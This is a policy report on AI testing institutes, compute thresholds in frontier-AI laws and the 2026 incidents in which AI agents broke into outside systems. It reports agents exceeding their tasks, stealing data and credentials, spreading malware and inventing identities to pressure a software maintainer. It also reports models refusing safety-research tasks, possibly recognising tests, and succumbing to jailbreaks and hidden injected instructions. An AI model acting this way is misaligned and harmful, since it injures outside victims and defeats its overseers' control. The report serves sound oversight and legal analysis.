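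CAISI began 2026 with growing political support but little money. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for it, according to the newsletter Federal Budget IQ. The think tank IFP included part of a loan from a government technology fund and put CAISI's funding nearer $15 million. It estimated that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. At a hearing in January, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, wants to establish CAISI in law and thinks it needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

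According to a NIST presentation, the administration asked Congress to raise the budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027. The requested amount is only slightly above IFP's minimum. The presentation describes the purpose as speeding up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI.

In June CAISI lost its leading role in testing for hacking abilities. In his order of 2 June, which created the voluntary 30-day review, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, and the centre had reportedly been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

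The Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the agency and publish where possible. He argued that open findings help all later researchers. CAISI's reports had also warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models, which a classified report cannot do.

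The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding the details of an attack, but not the overall result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Without published results, the public has to trust both the developer and the government's tester.

Some public testing continued at the agency. In July NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas using data that only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data private matters because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability being tested. By December, within six months of proposals to quieten CAISI, politicians had drafted the SAFE AI Act. It would have made CAISI a regulator with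 power over the pace of AI research and one of the most powerful AI agencies in the world.

### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. AISI (2026) lists them as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India and China are not members.

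In December 2025 the network met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from its name, as its two leading members had already done. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network now concentrates on how to test models well, not on what governments should do about the results. Its members published points of agreement and open questions in February 2026 (AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). In July they published a guide to automated testing, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which covers practical matters such as defining a test's purpose and choosing suitable evaluations. The narrower agenda probably helped to keep the United States involved. NIST (2026)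 promised that CAISI would use the network "to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

Common testing methods let institutes compare their results. If one institute gives a model ten attempts at each task and another gives it one, their scores will differ even though the model is the same, and a company could cite whichever result it preferred. In 2025 members of the network tested two openly available models with translated prompts in ten languages and found that the safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. No single institute had native speakers of all ten languages. However, the network cannot require companies to submit models or members to share their findings.

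### Three evaluations

CAISI's best-known evaluation, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also hid hostile instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a harmless job. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models.

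Differences that large are unlikely to come from small choices in the design. But CAISI chose both the subject and the comparison, and it has a duty to promote American AI. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, sceptics can repeat much of the work, and CAISI needed no agreement with the company. The evaluation shows how much a government can learn about open models without permission.

AISI found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months (AISI). The gap gives legislators a rough deadline for responding to a new danger. If a closed model shows a dangerous hacking ability in January, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability by summer, without the filters the original developer added. The estimate covers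 only hacking, and the gap for biology could be quite different.

It is harder to test whether a model would work against the people who use it. AISI gave four frontier models the role of coding assistants inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. It found no confirmed cases, though two Anthropic models often refused to help with safety-related tasks. AISI acknowledges that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, so a good score may mean that a model is trustworthy or only that it behaves well when watched. Testers currently cannot fully separate the two.

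### The test that went wrong

In July 2026, AISI's own testing became a source of risk. AISI was running seven models, 122 times in total, to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. The testers had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities.

In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

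Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about one in five, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Some instructions also contained mistakes that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. These mistakes do not explain every case, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where the task was solvable.

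AISI also found mixed evidence about whether the model thought the people were part of the game, and could not be certain when the model understood that it was acting in the real world.

The institute's precautions had not kept up with the models. The activity began on 25 July, but general security monitoring detected it only on 28 July, when data left through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then shut down the tests within an hour. They had not been watching the agents as they worked, and had not instructed them to leave outsiders alone because earlier models had not required that instruction. AISI has since started to tighten internet access and introduce live monitoring, and wants METR to review the case independently.

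Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI closely, introduced the news with "It happened again", because OpenAI's models had already broken into another company during a test. AISI points out that in its own case the agents did not escape from a sealed environment, because the testers had deliberately left the internet connection open. That makes the failure easier to fix but no more excusable. A mistake can do more harm when the ability under test is more dangerous, so an institute that asks for models without their filters needs containment at least as good as the developer's. This also applies to the AI Office, whose rules let it demand the same kind of access.

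### Cooperation or compulsion

AISI has had considerable success without legal powers. After a slow start following the Bletchley summit, developers gave it versions of their models that the public never sees. Its supporters argue that developers cooperated because AISI could not punish them, so an engineer could explain a weakness without supplying evidence for a fine. A legal power can secure access to a model without securing that kind of help, since a reluctant company could hand the model over on the last permitted day and make no one available to answer questions.

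The EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to models only since August 2026, so its record is too short to show whether legal powers work better than AISI's voluntary approach. Until recently, developers had reason to think that refusing AISI access would lead to the British law that Labour had promised, so AISI's success does not prove that companies cooperate best without threats.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, quotes a senior official's reason, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the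 company had not submitted a model.

The administration reversed its request in October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of interruption. A gap of that length matters because AISI's advance testing is useful only if it finishes before release, and a company may allow just a few weeks for it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on its privileged access, and suggest that it put more effort into research and helping private testing firms.

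A British statute might have made a difference in this case, because a company with a legal duty to give AISI access would have had a good reason to decline another government's request to withhold it. A statutory right of access protects an institute against unwilling companies and informal pressure from other governments, but not against their export controls.

Establishing an institute in law would also protect it from its own government. CAISI exists by decision of the Commerce Department, so the White House could sideline it with an order and, reportedly, an instruction to stop publishing. AISI is a directorate of a ministry, and a future minister could do the same to it. Parliament could prevent this by giving AISI a right to publish its findings, with exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets. This would place little burden on developers and need not make AISI a regulator.

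## Which developers and models the laws cover

Most laws on frontier models use training compute to define which developers and models they cover, and therefore who must test models, report incidents or give officials access. The American state laws also use a revenue test.

### Why laws count operations

Ideally, a law would select models by what they can do, but nobody knows that until the developer has trained and tested them. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, and compute is a rough guide to ability because of scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls compute thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" and describes them as a way to pick out models for closer attention.

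The European Commission (2025) provides for two ways of estimating compute, one based on a model's architecture and the other on the hardware. The usual architectural estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count toward the total.

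Training a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would perform the same 7.2 × 10^25 operations in about 104 days.

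The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at more than 10^26, as did the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 in the US Congress. South Korea's threshold is at least 10^26, with two further conditions on how advanced and how risky the model is.

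*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the compute used for frontier models has grown by a factor of about four to five each year over the past decade. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds is only about a year and a half of growth.

### One model under every regime

The table shows which rules would apply to two hypothetical companies, one with annual revenue of $300 million and the other with $3 billion. Each offers the model in the example worldwide, has trained no larger model and has spent less than $10 billion on AI over the past three years.

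| Regime | What triggers coverage | At $300 million | At $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Full safety duties; maximum fine €15 million | Full safety duties; maximum fine about $90 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Not covered |
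| South Korea's safety duties | At least 10^26 operations and two other conditions | Not covered, though labelling rules apply | The same, but a foreign company needs a local representative |
| China | A public service that can influence opinion | Must file before launch | Must file before launch |
| Japan | No threshold | General duty to cooperate | General duty to cooperate |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | No specific duties | No specific duties |
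| US order of June 2026 | Designation by the NSA's director, based on hacking ability | Voluntary review if designated | Voluntary review if designated |
| September accord | A list of six companies | Only if it signed | Only if it signed |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 operations | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (strictest tier) | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Not covered | Not covered |

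The EU would require a company of either size to evaluate the model and assess its systemic risks, while the three American states would require nothing. The company could argue to the Commission that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. The company's revenue affects the maximum EU fine. South Korea requires a foreign company to appoint a representative if its revenue exceeds 1 trillion won (about $670 million). In the American states, revenue matters only once a model has passed 10^26.

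### Reinforcement learning and the revenue test

The company could pass 10^26 without training a new model. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and software strengthens the behaviour that leads to good answers. The state laws count this compute along with the original training, so later training can push a model over the threshold, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. If reinforcement learning took 40% as much compute as pretraining, the example model's total would rise to 1.008 × 10^26.

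The company might dispute that figure. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, some of which the developer discards, and the state laws do not specify whether discarded attempts count. The AI Act's preamble is somewhat clearer, because it counts the computing used to generate artificial training data. All these thresholds leave out the computing a model uses to answer questions, even though a model that spends longer reasoning can solve harder problems.

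Now that the model is over the threshold, most of the company's duties in the American states depend on its revenue. With revenue of $300 million, it must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid it from punishing safety staff who report dangers. But none of the three states lets the attorney general seek the main civil penalty from a company of this size.

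At $3 billion, the company also takes on the duties of a large developer: a safety framework, summaries of its risk assessments, reports on internal use, disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, and an annual audit in Illinois. It can face penalties in all three states.

The revenue test counts the previous calendar year's sales, including affiliates' sales, so a large group cannot avoid the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. SB 53 first set the threshold at $100 million, but it was raised to $500 million to meet opponents' objections, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025). A company with $300 million in revenue would have been a large developer under the earlier draft.

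The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is not small in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates from Anthropic's comments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and used about 3.4 × 10^25 operations. At similar prices, 10^26 operations would cost around $100 million. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and still have no duty to publish a framework because its revenue was still low.

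### Distilled and modified models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model can acquire much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's original RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The 2026 amendments removed that rule, so a distilled model trained with 10^24 operations no longer counts as a frontier model under any of the three state laws, even if it is nearly as dangerous as the original.

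Under California's law, a protected employee could still report a dangerous distilled model, because the whistleblower rules cover dangers from any general model a frontier developer makes, according to the text in AGORA. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving such models. The legislature also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

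Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk, without any change to the law, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. But it must first discover that the model is dangerous, and developers have no duty to notify it of models below the compute threshold.

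As Slaughter and May explain, the EU normally treats a company that modifies another company's open-weight model as a developer in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the example model would therefore become a developer only if it could not know or estimate the original compute.

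California's wording suggests a narrower rule, based on the computing that a company has itself used, or intends to use, for training. A company that downloads someone else's frontier model and trains it with another 10^24 operations has apparently not passed the threshold itself. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law as excluding companies that only host others' models or build applications on them. Cooley advises companies that retrain or otherwise materially modify a model to check whether they are covered, since the statutes do not settle every case. South Korea's draft notice goes further than either state law, and could impose every safety duty on a company that makes a fairly small change to someone else's model.

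Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little training, far below the EU's threshold, and may make the model much more dangerous than extensive training in Portuguese would. The original developer therefore has to consider what others might do with its weights before publishing them, because afterwards it may be the only company with safety duties.

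### Foreign developers and internal models

On paper, a developer's nationality makes little difference to its duties. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* confirms. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, in effect every major frontier developer in the world.

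That may be slightly too broad for California. Cooley notes that SB 53 has no express territorial limit, and that Californian courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. This presumption would give little protection to a company that sells its model to Californians, but it might protect one whose weights reached the state only because somebody else hosted them. Even if the law applies, the attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American staff or assets.

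The American compute threshold may exclude more foreign models than geographic limits do. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, includes four from the Chinese companies ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei. Their estimated training compute ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk but well below the American threshold.

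The rules differ more for a model that a company uses only in-house. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on training, so it applies before any release. But the state's rules on internal use apply only to large developers, so state officials might learn nothing about a smaller developer's internal model unless an incident occurred or an employee came forward.

New York copied these rules on internal use but limited their reach. Its act, in the version published by the New York State Senate (2026), applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model that a company trained in Texas and used only in its San Francisco office would fall outside the act. The act also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, but California's law does not. China's rules do not cover models that the public cannot use, and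 it is unclear how far the EU's safety duties apply before release.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), from a dozen developers, and 22 more that might have reached that level. Only two had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. These figures are now well over a year old. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that still only a handful of models were above 10^26 FLOP, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

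Outsiders cannot count the covered models precisely because many developers do not disclose their compute. Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from a model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator that suspects a company of not reporting a covered model will therefore usually need the company's own records.

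Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, with a median estimate of 165. For 10^26 operations, they forecast between 45 and 148 models, with a median of 81. They assume that past trends in spending will continue. The number of models the laws cover could be lower, because some of these models may never be available in Europe or America, or higher, because companies that modify existing models could add to the total.

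The EU's threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. On Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded both listed models from the French company Mistral, but also GPT-4 and nearly every other model with a numerical estimate. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

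Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to find models with new and poorly understood abilities, it should rise as frontier models use more compute. If it is meant to find models that could do serious harm, there is a case for lowering it, because better data and training methods let developers get more ability from the same compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for these gains. It would track ability more closely, but regulators and companies would have to agree on how much to adjust for each improvement.

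Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would keep a regulator's workload steady. But a company could not be sure whether the law covered its model without knowing how much compute its rivals had used. A model could also cease to be covered, without becoming any safer, because another company had trained a larger one.

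### Capability or company instead of compute

A trigger based on capability would solve the problem of distilled models because it would apply however a model had learned to write malicious software. The EU's underlying legal test is already capability, and a model trained with enough compute is presumed to meet it. The June order in the United States relies on the NSA's tests of hacking ability. But under a capability trigger, a company cannot know its duties until it has trained the model, and it has a reason not to test thoroughly if a high score brings more regulation. A regulator could run the tests itself, but would need access to models that it did not yet know were covered. In *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), LexisNexis described the Commission as under-resourced for judging models on qualitative grounds.

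Company-based triggers suit risks that arise across a whole organisation, such as poor security or careless internal use. They would also cover distilled and unreleased models. Revenue is fairly easy to verify, but a revenue threshold misses well-funded start-ups with little revenue and could include a profitable retailer that trains harmless models. Spending on AI development, which the July FRONTIER Act combines with revenue, is a better measure of what a company can build. The September accord avoids measurement by naming its members, but a new developer would join only if it chose to.

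SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider several practical criteria when it recommends new definitions, including whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can check. Developers can readily tell in advance whether a compute threshold will cover them, but it is hard for outsiders to verify how much compute they used. Capability is the measure most closely tied to the danger, but it is hard for developers to predict and for outsiders to check unless the tests are public.

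Each trigger misses different cases, so a law will miss fewer if meeting any one of them is enough. California requires both high compute and high revenue before its main duties apply, so a developer that falls below either threshold avoids them. The EU combines a compute presumption with a power to designate models, which works better provided the Commission has the staff to use that power. California's legislature could let a state agency designate a distilled model or a start-up that poses catastrophic risks, while keeping the present thresholds for everyone else.

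## One set of incidents under each law: the AI break-ins of summer 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into the computer systems of at least five outside organisations. Both companies are large enough to be covered by the EU's and California's rules on frontier developers. It is harder to say whether those rules required the companies to report the break-ins, and how soon.

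### What happened

The most serious case began as an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and took four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag suspicious activity until 19 July. The company connected that activity to the intrusion the next day, told Hugging Face, and announced its role on 21 July.

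A prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) described on 23 July as recently released, was also involved.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. An internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs.

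OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had told the models that the tests had no internet connection, but had mistakenly left them connected. One model took credentials from a company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another put malicious software online for about an hour. The software ran on 15 real systems, and the model obtained a security company's credentials. The third model broke into a company's online application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

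Anthropic identified the three cases on 24 July and began notifying the victims on 27 July. At first it could reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything. It later raised its count to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Irregular also told OpenAI on 29 July about an incident in which a similar mistake had given OpenAI's models internet access (OpenAI).

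The Australian case began with a research task, not a hacking test. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent took public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might have been compromised.

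OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the responsible agency, until 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. The government also lost time. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

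### Which incidents the laws made reportable

| Rules | In force that summer? | What a developer must report | Deadline | Was a report due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the Commission could enforce only from 2 August | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | Without undue delay | Disputed |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Probably for Hugging Face, if the Act applied |
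| California | Yes | Four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | No, according to the state |
| New York | No, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois | No, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California | Shorter than California's | No |
| South Korea | Safety duties yes; detailed reporting rules still a draft | Under the draft, malfunctions that infringe fundamental rights, among others | 24 hours under the draft | No fixed deadline applied |
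| September accord | No, signed on 29 September | No legal duty | None | No |
| Australia, Britain and Japan | No specific duty on frontier developers | None | None | No |

The Code of Practice sets the reporting deadlines that the AI Act leaves open. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property.

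The Hugging Face break-in fits the five-day category well. OpenAI knew of its role on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July if the Act applied to the tests. Under the same rule, Anthropic's would have been due by 29 July, although the company could argue that its incidents were not serious enough. The case for a European report is weakest for the Medicare breach, because the agent apparently reached no personal records and the affected agency was outside the EU.

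A company that filed no report could also argue that it violated only the Code, which carries no fines, since the Act's own definition of a serious incident has no separate category for cyberattacks. The Commission could answer that taking over dozens of servers is serious harm to property, though nobody has yet tested that reading in court.

California's SB 53 was fully in force, but the state concluded that it did not apply because the Hugging Face hack fell below the law's reporting threshold, Pho reported. Going through the law's four categories shows why.

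The first covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The second covers harm from a catastrophic risk. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is the kind of conduct the definition describes, but nobody reported harm on the scale it requires. The third covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but this injured nobody.

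The fourth category comes closest. It requires no injury and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, and the company called the incident a "warning shot", but defeating a technical barrier isn't obviously deception. The category also excludes evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, though OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking of assigned targets, so that exclusion may not have applied. California could have defended a stricter reading than the one it chose. The Anthropic cases fit less well, since those models mostly operated on the assumption that they were doing the assigned exercise.

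California's SB 53 did not exempt the incidents just because the models were in testing. The statute's reporting form, reproduced by CounselStack, includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so legislators evidently expected some incidents to happen inside companies. The attorney general could also ask whether OpenAI had kept the promises about internal use in its safety framework, since breaking one would violate SB 53 even though the hack itself was not reportable.

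New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline for reporting an incident but barely change the definition of one. If the Hugging Face break-in happened again in January 2027, New York's deadline would be only 72 hours, but OpenAI would probably again not have to report the break-in. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a wider definition. It covered a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that this definition excluded what its agents did.

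South Korea's act already required developers of the largest models to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but the 24-hour deadline was only a proposal. Under the draft, a regulator might have treated the theft of private data as an infringement of property or privacy rights. The regulator would also have had to show that the models met the act's three conditions and that the incident affected the Korean market or users in Korea, which the Medicare breach almost certainly did not.

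### When the clock starts, and who hears

All these deadlines run from when a developer learns of an incident. California's 15 days, for example, begin with discovery (Mayer Brown, 2025). If the Medicare breach had been reportable, OpenAI's record of 12 August would have set a deadline of 13 August under the Korean draft, 15 August in New York, 17 August under the EU's Code and 27 August in California. OpenAI sent its email two weeks after the last of these dates.

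None of the deadlines would have helped during the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months, and might have stayed that way if OpenAI had not announced its own breach. A deadline that depends on discovery gives a company little reason to search its records, and may discourage it from searching. The EU partly addresses this because the AI Act also requires developers to keep track of serious incidents. The AI Office can therefore ask what monitoring a company had in place, even when the company says it knew of nothing to report.

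Reports also go to regulators, not victims. Under SB 53, California may share a report with its governor and legislature, other state agencies and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but nobody is obliged to warn an agency in Canberra. The public would not have learned of the incident from the report either, since CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. Even with a reporting duty in California, Services Australia would still have depended on OpenAI's email or a call from American officials.

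Countries without an AI reporting duty still have general laws, and Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, has examined how criminal and privacy law might apply when an AI model gains unauthorised access. These laws fit poorly. Australia's privacy law requires the organisation that holds personal information to report a serious data breach, so the duty would fall on the victim, which may not know about the breach. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July, nobody in the Australian government knew that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal five weeks earlier.

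### What the authorities did

The EU has gone furthest in using its existing powers. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and in October sent the companies formal requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On security, the office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

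Virkkunen also met the Act's scientific panel that month. Its members warned that many incidents may go unreported and that leading developers are building more powerful models with inadequate security, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had hit organisations based in the EU. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Neither the requests nor the reported plans are a finding that anyone broke the law.

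In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom responded by ordering state agencies to develop AI safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). An executive order cannot change SB 53's definition of an incident, so the legislature would have to do that.

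American consumer and criminal laws were quicker to use than the new AI statutes. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The court may have to decide whether a company can be responsible for hacking that none of its employees ordered, which SB 53 does not address.

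In Australia, where no AI law applied, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late notice. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and announced policy changes later in the year.

### Does the AI Act exempt research and testing?

The companies' best defence in Europe is that the AI Act did not apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, made the companies' case most firmly, and his argument has three premises.

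The first is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Article 2 does contain this exclusion, and Scannell concludes that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. Under the same article, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory. Nobody at OpenAI planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers, so the exception probably does not help the Commission much, even though the agents reached the real internet.

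The second premise is that the break-ins happened before the models were on the market. That is true of OpenAI's prototype but less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU by 10 July, the exclusion would not cover later tests of it, because its wording is limited to testing before market release. The same question arises for each Anthropic model, and the answer depends on the date of each test. The Commission therefore needs each model's EU release date and a record of which model did what.

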